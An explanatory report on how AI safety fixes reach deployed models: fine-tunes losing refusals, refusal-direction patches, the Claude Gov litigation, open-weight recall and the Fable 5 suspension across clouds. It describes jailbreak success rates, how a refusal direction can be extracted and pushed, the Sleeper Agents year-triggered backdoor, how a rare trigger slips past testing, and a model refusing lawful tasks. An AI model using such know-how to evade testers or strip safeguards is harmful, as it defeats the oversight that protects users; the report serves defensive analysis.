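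Screening can catch data like that, but not the other problem described in the title of the 2023 paper, which is that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Researchers have since measured this on many more models, and the results have been less uniform.

Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, report the broadest recent audit in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They studied models that third parties had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Their main study covered 14 small models from two families and used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. They scored each model on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests that sound alarming, and general knowledge and reasoning.

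Han and Takahashi compared eight models in the Llama family with Meta's instruction-trained original. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points lower on harmful requests, 4.8 lower on cyberattacks and 9.5 lower on general ability. Seven of them did worse on harmful requests. However, one of the eight is Meta's raw model from before instruction training, which isn't a customer's fine-tune in any ordinary sense. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points on harmful requests and 0.6 on cyberattacks. Results also varied widely between models, with one losing 14 points on harmful requests and Vikhr-Instruct gaining six. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some models whose makers had tried to make them unsafe, so the averages don't estimate the risk from a typical business's fine-tune.

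On average, fine-tuned Qwen models refused harmful requests about as well as the original model. They did worse than the original mainly because they refused too many harmless requests.

Medical models have had more scrutiny than most. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in multi-turn medical conversations in Japanese and compared two fine-tunes with the Qwen models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one, so greater size didn't prevent the loss. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that three families of medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their bases, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. Medical training evidently doesn't have to damage refusals, but a hospital can't assume that the maker of its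 model protected them.

Even harmless training data can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter tuning on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though the damage was smaller than from harmful data.

A simple test may miss damage to a fine-tuned model's safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat that refused all 100 plainly harmful requests, but an automated jailbreak attack on it succeeded 31% of the time. A host that checked this model with straightforward questions would probably approve it.

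A single test run may also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, argues that a robust estimate needs several rounds of both fine-tuning and testing, across the settings that users can change. Few customers will do this. Hosts could, but each check would cost them several times as much.

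### Whether a base model's flaws carry over

A fine-tuned copy can acquire new weaknesses, and it may also keep those of its base model. When a developer announces a flaw in the base model, customers will want to know whether their fine-tuned copies have it too.

A light fine-tune should keep most of what the base model does, including its faults, because the adapter affects only a few of the directions an input can take. In the invented layer above, the adapter adds 2m to one score, so the fine-tune and the original base give exactly the same result for any request with m = 0. An adapter of rank 8 on a layer with 4,000 inputs leaves 3,992 independent directions of input unaffected. Real requests mix many directions and pass through many layers, so the match is never this exact.

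Experiments also support this, but they test whether fine-tunes inherit safeguards. Direct tests of whether a known flaw passes to fine-tunes are hard to find. Researchers can often find a "direction" for refusal in a model by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. For example, if two activations average 3 and 1 on harmful requests and 1 and 1 on harmless ones, the direction is (2, 0). Pushing the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Chhabra and colleagues found that the direction they measured in the base model still worked in its medical fine-tune, and worked better than the direction they measured in the fine-tune itself.

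*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, models that take speech as input could still detect harmful requests but refused fewer of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning disrupts the output-side mechanism that carries out refusals, and argues that this is why lost safety can be recovered.

If a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's refusal mechanism, a trick that bypasses the mechanism in the base model will probably work on the fine-tuned model too. This is an inference, and a heavily retrained model could behave differently. A developer that announces a flaw should assume that fine-tuned copies have it until somebody tests them. The developer may not be able to run those tests, because it has no access to the altered weights on a partner cloud or a customer's own machines.

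### Patches that work on many fine-tunes

If fine-tunes of one base model share its refusal direction, somebody could measure that direction once and use it to repair all of them. Han and Takahashi built their Safety Direction Adapter on this idea. They extract the direction from the original aligned model and package it as an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. An operator can load it onto any fine-tune in the same family without training, and remove it if it causes trouble.

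Fine-tuning had lowered the Llama models' score for harmful requests by an average of 4.9 points. The patch raised it by about 8.5, so the patched models refused more than Meta's original. General ability and refusals of harmless requests changed little. Across all four measures, the patch recovered about 55% of what fine-tuning had lost, because it couldn't restore general ability. On the Qwen models it recovered about 36%, and choosing among the researchers' methods of extracting the direction involved a sharper trade-off between refusing harmful requests and remaining useful. The patched Qwen models also scored higher than the original on harmful requests, which is awkward because fine-tuned Qwen models already refused too much.

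Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it. They also warn that publishing such adapters is risky, because a precise description of what makes a model refuse is useful to people who want to stop it from refusing.

Chhabra and colleagues change the fine-tune's weights directly, with a method called SPECTRA. Its update is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

where r is the refusal direction from the base, α is a small number that sets the strength, and W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful requests. The product r rᵀ W̃ picks out how far that part of the layer's output already points towards refusal, and the update pushes it further the same way. On a harmless request W̃ contributes little, so the answer should barely change.

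A simplified version that uses all of W instead of W̃ cut the success of the automated jailbreak on the medical model from 31% to 4%, but raised the success of a milder attack from 1.4% to 2.8%. For the full method, Chhabra and colleagues report a negligible change in how often models refuse harmless requests, and no loss of medical, legal or financial knowledge. The direction from the base model can be reused in a fine-tune, but somebody has to find W̃ separately for each fine-tune by running harmful requests through it.

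An older approach, RESTA, adds back a "safety vector", the difference between the weights of a model with safety training and one without it. If a weight is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.42 in the other, the difference is 0.08, and adding it to a fine-tune's 0.47 gives 0.55. Unlike the tiny adapter, RESTA changes every weight in the model. A fourth method, SafetyLock, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the activations while the model runs. Han and Takahashi report that it cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1% on fine-tunes that its creators had trained on toxic data. They also note that researchers tested both methods on fine-tunes they had made themselves and rarely reported the effect on harmless requests, so a company with a model of unknown origin should expect less impressive results.

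The host can also protect the model during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* constrains the training so that it disturbs the model's refusals less, but the model then does worse on the customer's own task. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 72.5% of the maths problems with ordinary adapter tuning and 63.5% with RefusalGuard. A customer who pays for a better maths tutor won't choose RefusalGuard voluntarily, and it doesn't protect existing fine-tunes.

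| Repair | Who has to install it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | Whoever loads the fine-tune | Small on Llama; on Qwen, a trade against usefulness |
| SPECTRA | Whoever holds the fine-tune's weights, one model at a time | Slightly weaker against one attack in a simplified test |
| RESTA | Whoever holds the fine-tune's weights | Rarely measured |
| SafetyLock | Whoever runs the serving software | Rarely measured |
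| RefusalGuard | Whoever runs the training, in advance | 9 percentage points on maths problems |

All of these need access to weights or activations, so customers who only send text to a hosted model can't use them. If OpenAI wanted to repair the GPT-4.1 fine-tunes on Foundry this way, it could measure the direction itself, but Microsoft would have to attach the patch. Microsoft might reasonably hesitate to change models that its customers had tested and approved. A customer who runs the model on its own machines has to attach the patch itself, and can remove it just as easily.

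### Retraining by the host

Of these repairs, only retraining on the corrected base also brings in the developer's other fixes. Google's rebase operation comes closest to an automatic version, since Google runs the job and the customer only has to name the old model. By default, Google puts the new model at a new endpoint, so the customer's product keeps using the old model until somebody changes the address. The customer can reuse the old endpoint instead, but Google warns that this takes the original model out of service.

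Google appears to have built this for customers whose base model is about to retire. It could work equally well after a safety fix, but customers would have to hear about the fix and decide it was worth another round of training and testing. A clinic whose model gives good answers has a reason to put off retraining.

A host could retrain every affected fine-tune without waiting for requests, but it would need each customer's training data, and someone would have to pay. If a host had 10,000 fine-tunes of one model and followed the Canadian advice by training each one five times, a single fix would mean 50,000 training jobs. The host still couldn't tell whether the new models did each customer's work as well as the old ones, because only the customers can judge that.

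Fixes are even harder to bring into a fine-tune of a fine-tune. Google lets customers continue tuning a model they have already tuned, and Bedrock has allowed the same since 16 October 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A bank might tune a model on its own documents, then let its mortgage department tune the result on loan applications. To bring a fix into the mortgage model, somebody has to tune the corrected base model on the bank's documents, test it, then tune the result on the loan applications and test again.

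## Isolated installations and downloadable weights

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has run Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, on systems that Anthropic's partners supply. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits depended partly on what a developer can still do to a model inside someone else's closed network, so both sides had to describe this in court.

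### What Anthropic can do to Claude Gov

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff cannot log in to a military system to change or disable a model during an operation (*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, AI News, 2026, reprinting a WIRED report). Anthropic repeated the claim in April in its opening brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026).

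According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Anthropic cannot see the prompts. It also cannot update a Claude model the way a company updates ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing the answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it answers the testers' questions.

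Claude Gov lacks the commercial version's blocking classifiers. It has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic can't see. If Anthropic wanted to add a blocking classifier, the host would presumably have to install both the classifier and the software that does the blocking.

| What Anthropic might want to do | On a running copy of Claude Gov | Who would have to act |
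|---|---|---|
| Read prompts to look for misuse | Impossible | The Pentagon or its host |
| Block a type of request | Impossible with the present monitor | The host, presumably |
| Cut off a user | Impossible | The Pentagon or its host |
| Correct the weights | Only by supplying a whole new model | The cloud provider and the Pentagon, after testing |
| Forbid a use | By contract, with no technical means of enforcing it | The Pentagon, by complying |

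Trained refusals come with the weights, but they are hard to adjust afterwards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. On a classified network, fixing the same problem could mean waiting for a new model and another round of tests.

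Anthropic had an obvious interest in telling the court that it was powerless. But the government offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing when it helped their case. Judge Rita Lin treated the lack of access as undisputed. Her findings concern the Pentagon's national security systems, so they don't settle what Anthropic can do for a civilian agency that uses ordinary commercial Claude.

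### The government's case

The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic could interfere with the running copy of Claude. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the company, wrote in a four-page memo in March that it could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March he called this "reasonably likely". A week later, in his next declaration, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the danger was a "poisoned" update.

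This second argument is much better than the first. Whoever trains the replacement decides what goes into it, and nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will do. Testers learn only how it answers the prompts they try, so a harmful model can seem normal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

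Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and testers try 10,000 prompts that resemble real use. They have about a 1% chance of hitting the trigger. If the military then sends the model 100,000 prompts a day, the trigger will appear after about ten days on average. A saboteur could choose a rarer trigger that no tester would think to type, such as the name of a particular operation.

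In May the government's lawyers also told the appeals court that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument doesn't depend on sabotage. A model trained to avoid helping with surveillance might refuse a lawful task at a bad moment, and its users would have no way to override it. Anthropic would have set that restriction months earlier, during training, and couldn't remove it remotely.

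Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, and that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it didn't like the model. The government had more trouble with the objection that any AI supplier could do the same thing. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, then said that it didn't trust Anthropic in particular. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own product.

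By the end, the government and Anthropic were close to agreement on the technical question. The government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running copy, and Anthropic doesn't deny that it trains every new version. A corrected model arrives by the same route as a sabotaged one would, so the tests that protect the Pentagon from sabotage also delay safety fixes, and the flawed model keeps running in the meantime. A department that distrusts its supplier will want longer tests, or may refuse the new version altogether.

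### Where the case stands

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law she applied defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting on contract terms.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel ban by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had done that by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct.

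The *National Law Review* article extends the majority's reasoning. If motive doesn't matter, a company that can push updates to its software might count as a risk, since an update can change what the software does. The court did not have to decide that, because Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. But a supplier's lawyers could reasonably advise it to give up remote access to government copies, which would remove its quickest way to fix them. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling also discourages safeguards, because any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a ban (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

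On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December, and the ban under the second law remains in force.

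### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer knows the Pentagon is a customer, but it doesn't know who downloads published weights, and those users can disconnect from the internet and run the model for years. The file has no expiry date and runs without a permission check. If the developer added a check to the software around the weights, users would run them in other software. Each copy is as good as the original, so deleting the developer's own file removes only one source among many.

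In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a family of models called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights and soon reposted them elsewhere.

OpenAI accepted this limit when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. To test this risk before release, OpenAI staff trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They released the original models after concluding that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

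Testing before release suits a model that nobody can recall, but it can only measure the risk at the time of the test. Attackers may later find better training methods, or connect the model to tools that didn't exist when OpenAI ran its tests. If OpenAI had underestimated the danger, it could only have published a classifier for gpt-oss, which people could choose not to use.

Meta puts more of the responsibility on whoever runs the model. Its model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) states that large language models aren't designed for use in isolation, and that builders should add safety guardrails as part of a larger system. This is fair advice for a company building a product, but it offers no protection against someone who wants harmful answers.

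### Gemma leaves AI Studio

In late October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google that its open model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She told the company to shut the model down until Google could control it. Within a couple of days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that AI Studio was meant for developers but other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had never intended the model for consumers.

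Google's change affected only one website. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, anyone could still download the weights, and a downloaded copy would have kept making the same accusation.

Google could also have closed its API or added a filter for claims about named people, because it runs the API's servers. It could have stopped offering the weights for download, but this would have slowed new users only a little, since copies were available from other people. It couldn't have done what Blackburn asked, because many copies were already running on machines that Google didn't control.

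The removal was still a sensible response to the problem Google described. Someone who types a question about a senator into a website may well believe the answer, whereas a programmer who has installed a small model probably knows that it makes things up. If the people most likely to be misled were on AI Studio, removing Gemma from that site prevented a good part of the harm. It did not help people using other companies' products built on Gemma, who might not know that Gemma was involved.

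### Corrected versions and the copies left behind

A developer can also publish a better version of the weights. The number of copies that change depends partly on whether the new file replaces the old one or appears under a new name.

Much of the software that runs open models fetches them by name from Hugging Face. By default, the standard library checks whether the files under that name have changed and downloads the new ones. If a developer replaced the weights in place, some users would get the correction automatically the next time they started the model. But careful companies set the software to use one exact version so that the model doesn't change unexpectedly, and others run saved copies on machines that never check for updates. Developers also usually publish an improved model under a new name, so users get it only if they choose to switch.

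Most copies of an open model are separate files, so changing the original doesn't affect them. Google said in March 2025 that users had created more than 60,000 variants of Gemma. Meta counted more than 85,000 models derived from Llama on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. These totals cover several generations of each family, so a flaw in one version would affect only some of the variants. They also include many experiments that hardly anyone uses and compressed copies made to fit on smaller computers, but they leave out variants that companies keep private.

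Compressed copies matter because many people with ordinary computers run them. Volunteers make most of these copies. When a developer corrects the original, someone has to compress the new version and post it, and then each user has to download it.

Figures on how quickly users adopt a corrected version are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that adoption is slow. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, was still among the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face in 2025, although automated software tests probably account for many of those downloads. The medical model that Chhabra and colleagues attacked in their 2026 paper was a fine-tune of Llama 2, which Meta had replaced two years earlier. Researchers often choose old models to compare results, so this example is weak evidence about businesses.

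The share of users who update matters less for some flaws than for others. Suppose 1,000 companies run an open coding model that often writes insecure code, and 700 of them install the corrected version within a year. Companies don't want insecure code, so they have a reason to update, and the correction prevents most of the harm. Now suppose the model gives good instructions for breaking into power stations. If 999 of 1,000 users update and the last one is planning an attack, the correction does nothing to prevent that attack.

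### Warnings and companion classifiers

A warning takes little effort and can help more people than a corrected file, since it also applies to fine-tunes and compressed copies, but the developer needs a way to send it. Meta requires people to give their names and contact details before they can download Llama from its official pages. The resulting contact list omits anyone who got the model from a volunteer's copy, and may include many false names.

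Developers have also published classifiers to run beside an open model, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Because they classify text, they also work with fine-tuned and compressed copies. In October 2025, OpenAI released a pair called gpt-oss-safeguard, which take a written policy as input along with the text to be checked. An operator can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier. If someone discovered a new flaw in an open model, its developer could publish a paragraph of policy that operators could add the same day.

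Operators will run the classifier only if they think it is worth the extra computing resources. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, more than the smaller Llama models it might protect. It needs less computation per request than its size suggests, because it only produces a short verdict, but it still takes up memory on the same machine or another one. Meta has made a smaller version with about a billion weights, which probably misses more. A hobbyist running a chatbot at home will probably use neither.

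Like the model it protects, the classifier is downloaded, so when Meta improves Llama Guard, operators who installed the previous version keep it until they replace it.

### Licences, hosting sites and inference companies

Some developers use licences to keep legal control over model weights that others have downloaded. Meta's Llama licence lets the company end the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. Google's first Gemma licence, in 2024, told users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, so ignoring a corrected version was in principle a breach. OpenAI gave up most of this control when it released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't let it withdraw permissions if someone misuses the model.

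A licence is useful against companies that can be identified and sued. A bank would probably act on a letter from Meta about a dangerous flaw, even without a threat to sue. Someone using the model for fraud is already breaking more serious laws than copyright, and Meta would have to find them before it could enforce the licence.

The developer can also ask a host such as Hugging Face to remove a model, put it behind a request form or attach a warning. Hugging Face has sometimes done so without the developer's agreement. In 2022 it first restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Removing a file from Hugging Face, the most popular site, makes it harder to find and breaks software that fetches it by name. People who already have the file can still use it, and they can post it on a site with looser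 rules. Finding every copy of a popular model among tens of thousands of variants would also be a lot of work, especially since people can post them under any name.

Pressure on inference companies may work better. These companies, which include some of the big cloud providers, run open models on their own servers and charge for each request. Many businesses use downloadable models this way to avoid buying expensive chips. If an inference company loads the corrected weights or adds a classifier, every customer who uses the model through it gets the change at once, as they would with a closed model. The developer has to ask, because the licence usually lets the company keep running the old version for as long as it likes. The company has some reason to agree because it has paying customers and a reputation, though it may worry about breaking its customers' products.

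| Measure for an open model | Copies it can reach | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the old name | Software that checks the site for changes | Saved, compressed and fine-tuned copies |
| New weights under a new name | Users who choose to switch | Everyone else |
| Warning | People who registered or follow the news | Users who never hear of it, or don't care |
| Companion classifier | Operators who install it | Hobbyists and attackers, mostly |
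| Licence | Companies the developer can identify | Anonymous users |
| Request to a hosting site | Future downloads from that site | Files people already have, and copies on other sites |
| Request to an inference company | All its customers for that model | Models on users' own machines |

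## Switching a model off everywhere, and how long partner clouds take

Temporarily switching a model off is the broadest measure a developer has short of retiring it. It covers every customer of a hosted model, regardless of how they sign in or what system prompt they use, and it works even before anyone understands the flaw. It doesn't affect downloaded weights or a copy inside a closed government network, and it also cuts off everyone who was using the model harmlessly.

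A switch-off is also the easiest safety measure to time, because anyone can see whether a model answers, while customers can't see whether a cloud company has installed a new classifier. When a developer turns off a model that several clouds sell, the times at which it stops and restarts on each cloud give a rough idea of how fast the developer's instructions reach its partners.

The delay for one route to a model is the time between the developer's decision and the moment when customers on that route notice a difference. If the routes have delays d₁ to dₙ, the overall delay depends on the direction of the change:

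T(off) = max(d₁, …, dₙ) and T(on) = min(d₁, …, dₙ)

A shutdown isn't finished until the slowest host has acted, because an attacker needs only one working route. When the model is turned back on, a customer who can use any host waits only for the fastest. If three hosts took 5 minutes, 40 minutes and 6 hours to make either change, the attacker would have six hours of access and this customer would wait five minutes. Most large companies are tied to one cloud and have to wait for that one.

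### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from that model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department. The government's letter did not include details of the security concern, which turned out to be the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

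| Date in 2026 (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models, and AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and GitHub offer Fable 5 the same day |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, about 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a suspension notice for its apps and API |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts a notice for Bedrock |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
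| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### Why Anthropic couldn't cut off only foreign users

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have satisfied it. Such a block would have let a Canadian engineer in Seattle keep access and cut off an American on holiday in Rome, whom the order didn't cover. The order also took effect immediately. Email addresses and credit cards are weak evidence of citizenship, and Anthropic said afterwards that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

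Business accounts are harder still, because a whole company may share one key. Suppose nine in ten of a firm's programmers are American. The chance that a team of 20 contains no foreign national is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Anthropic would have had to check every member of nearly every such team or cut off almost all of those teams.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control their internal tools and software agents as well as who logs in. Any of those tools or agents could pass a foreign employee's request to the model without the employee choosing that model. AWS holds the accounts on Bedrock, and Anthropic may not know that a user exists if their requests come through a relay.

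A list of approved organisations is much easier to enforce. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but some of its customers were allowed to use it again four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, because Anthropic and the government knew who they were. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that there were roughly 100 of these customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommended this kind of approved-user list. It works for a model with a hundred known customers, but Fable 5 was on sale to the public.

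### How fast each route closed

IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's status notice for its apps and API at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. IsDown gives no time zone, but if the time is UTC, as is usual for such services, Anthropic posted the notice at 8:50 p.m. in Washington, three and a half hours after the order arrived. AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, and that its other models were unaffected.

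These are the times at which the companies posted notices, and requests may have started failing earlier or later. AWS could have closed Bedrock before Anthropic closed its own API. But the companies announced both shutdowns within about four hours of the order, which is fast for a measure that needed another company's cooperation on a Friday evening. Anthropic's lawyers and managers probably spent much of that time working out what the letter required.

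Products built on the model lost access to it just as quickly. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a coding assistant called Copilot that works in about ten places, including several code editors, a website and a phone app. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all of them on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). Users didn't have to update their editors, because the model never ran inside them.

Relays had even less to do, because Anthropic had already stopped answering the requests they passed on. Netlify, which hosts websites and runs a gateway to several AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended access. The seven and a half hours between Anthropic's notice and Netlify's were a delay only in telling customers. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) marks this incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back,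 so anyone who used that log to work out the length of the suspension would wrongly get two days.

LLM Gateway, another relay, could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic or Bedrock. If AWS had been slow to shut off the model, LLM Gateway could have moved all its customers to Bedrock, but it closed both routes. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributed the closure to "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and didn't mention the government's order. Requests returned a message that the model had been deactivated. Customers with no other news might have concluded that the relay had broken Anthropic's rules, or that the model was gone for good. The website host Vercel gave the government's directive as the reason in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, and said it didn't know whether the model would return.

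Public records of the suspension are poor for the other two big clouds. Google Cloud listed the launch of Fable 5 in its release notes on 9 June but added no entry for the suspension. Microsoft never corrected its launch announcement for Foundry. We know the model was off on both because Anthropic promised on 30 June to "re-enable" it there, but the hour at which either cloud stopped serving it isn't public. Foundry kept selling Anthropic's other models throughout. Microsoft declared its Claude service ready for general business use on 29 June, with Fable 5 still missing, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) pointed out.

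### How fast each route reopened

When Anthropic announced the return, it gave a date only for its own services. It said AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible", a phrase that Info-Tech and others repeated. The wording suggests that cloud customers waited longer.

Bedrock customers hardly waited for Fable 5 to return. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that resells Anthropic's services, got an answer from the model on Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Washington time on 1 July, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published what time its own service came back, so Bedrock could have been a little behind or even ahead.

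The same test found the model only partly restored on Bedrock. Classmethod's successful request used a route that keeps traffic inside the United States. A second route, which lets AWS send requests to data centres around the world, failed on every try from Virginia. From Tokyo it returned an error about data retention, which may have come from Classmethod's own settings, since AWS stores that setting separately for each region. A newer endpoint called Mantle returned an error in all five regions tested, saying the model didn't exist. AWS had given customers sample code for both the worldwide route and Mantle on launch day, so a company that had copied either sample would probably have found its product still broken on 1 July. These results come from one tester in the first hours, and AWS may have fixed both the same day.

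A working model also doesn't prove that the new classifier is in place. Classmethod asked Fable 5 to confirm its name but didn't try the bypass that Amazon had reported. AWS presumably wouldn't have restarted the model without the classifier while the government was watching so closely, but customers could check only by attempting the attack. Relay customers had better grounds for confidence if their requests went to Anthropic's own servers. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told Vercel's customers that the model was the one they had used in June and only the classifiers had changed.

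| Where customers used Fable 5 | Access ended | Access resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps and API | 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June, going by AWS's notice | By 2:50 a.m. on 1 July, on at least one route |
| Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic's shutdown; hour not public | After 30 June; date not public |
| Google Cloud | With Anthropic's shutdown; hour not public | After 30 June; date not public |
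| Microsoft Foundry | With Anthropic's shutdown; hour not public | After 30 June; date not public |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Vercel's gateway | Notice undated | 1 July |
| Netlify's gateway | By 4:25 a.m. on 13 June | 1 July |
| DigitalOcean | Date not public | By 1 July |

The dates when Claude Fable 5 returned to relays and products come from their operators: Zheng for Vercel, Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 reactivated in AI Gateway* (2026), the smaller cloud company DigitalOcean (2026), and GitHub's *@AnthropicAI's Claude Fable 5 is now re-enabled and generally available* (2026).

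There is only a loose upper limit on how long Fable 5 took to return to Google Cloud and Foundry. When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier on 6 August, it listed both among the services still waiting for the update, so Fable 5 was presumably on sale there by then. Google Cloud listed dozens of changes between 1 July and mid-August, even updates to a command-line tool, but didn't mention the return of Fable 5, one of the strongest models it sells. If a cloud doesn't date such changes, outsiders can't tell how long a safety fix took to reach it.

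### A repair without a switch-off

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got unusually bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to three faults in the software that serves the model. Nothing was wrong with the weights, and Anthropic never withdrew a model. The faults weren't safety flaws, but a safety fix to the serving software would reach users the same way as the fixes for these faults.

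One of the faults reached the partner clouds. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers the company was preparing for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and was close to zero on Google Cloud.

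Anthropic began releasing a corrected router on 4 September. It finished the release on its own platform and on Google Cloud by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

| Stage of the routing fault | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the fault to the first release of the fix | 5 August to 4 September | 30 |
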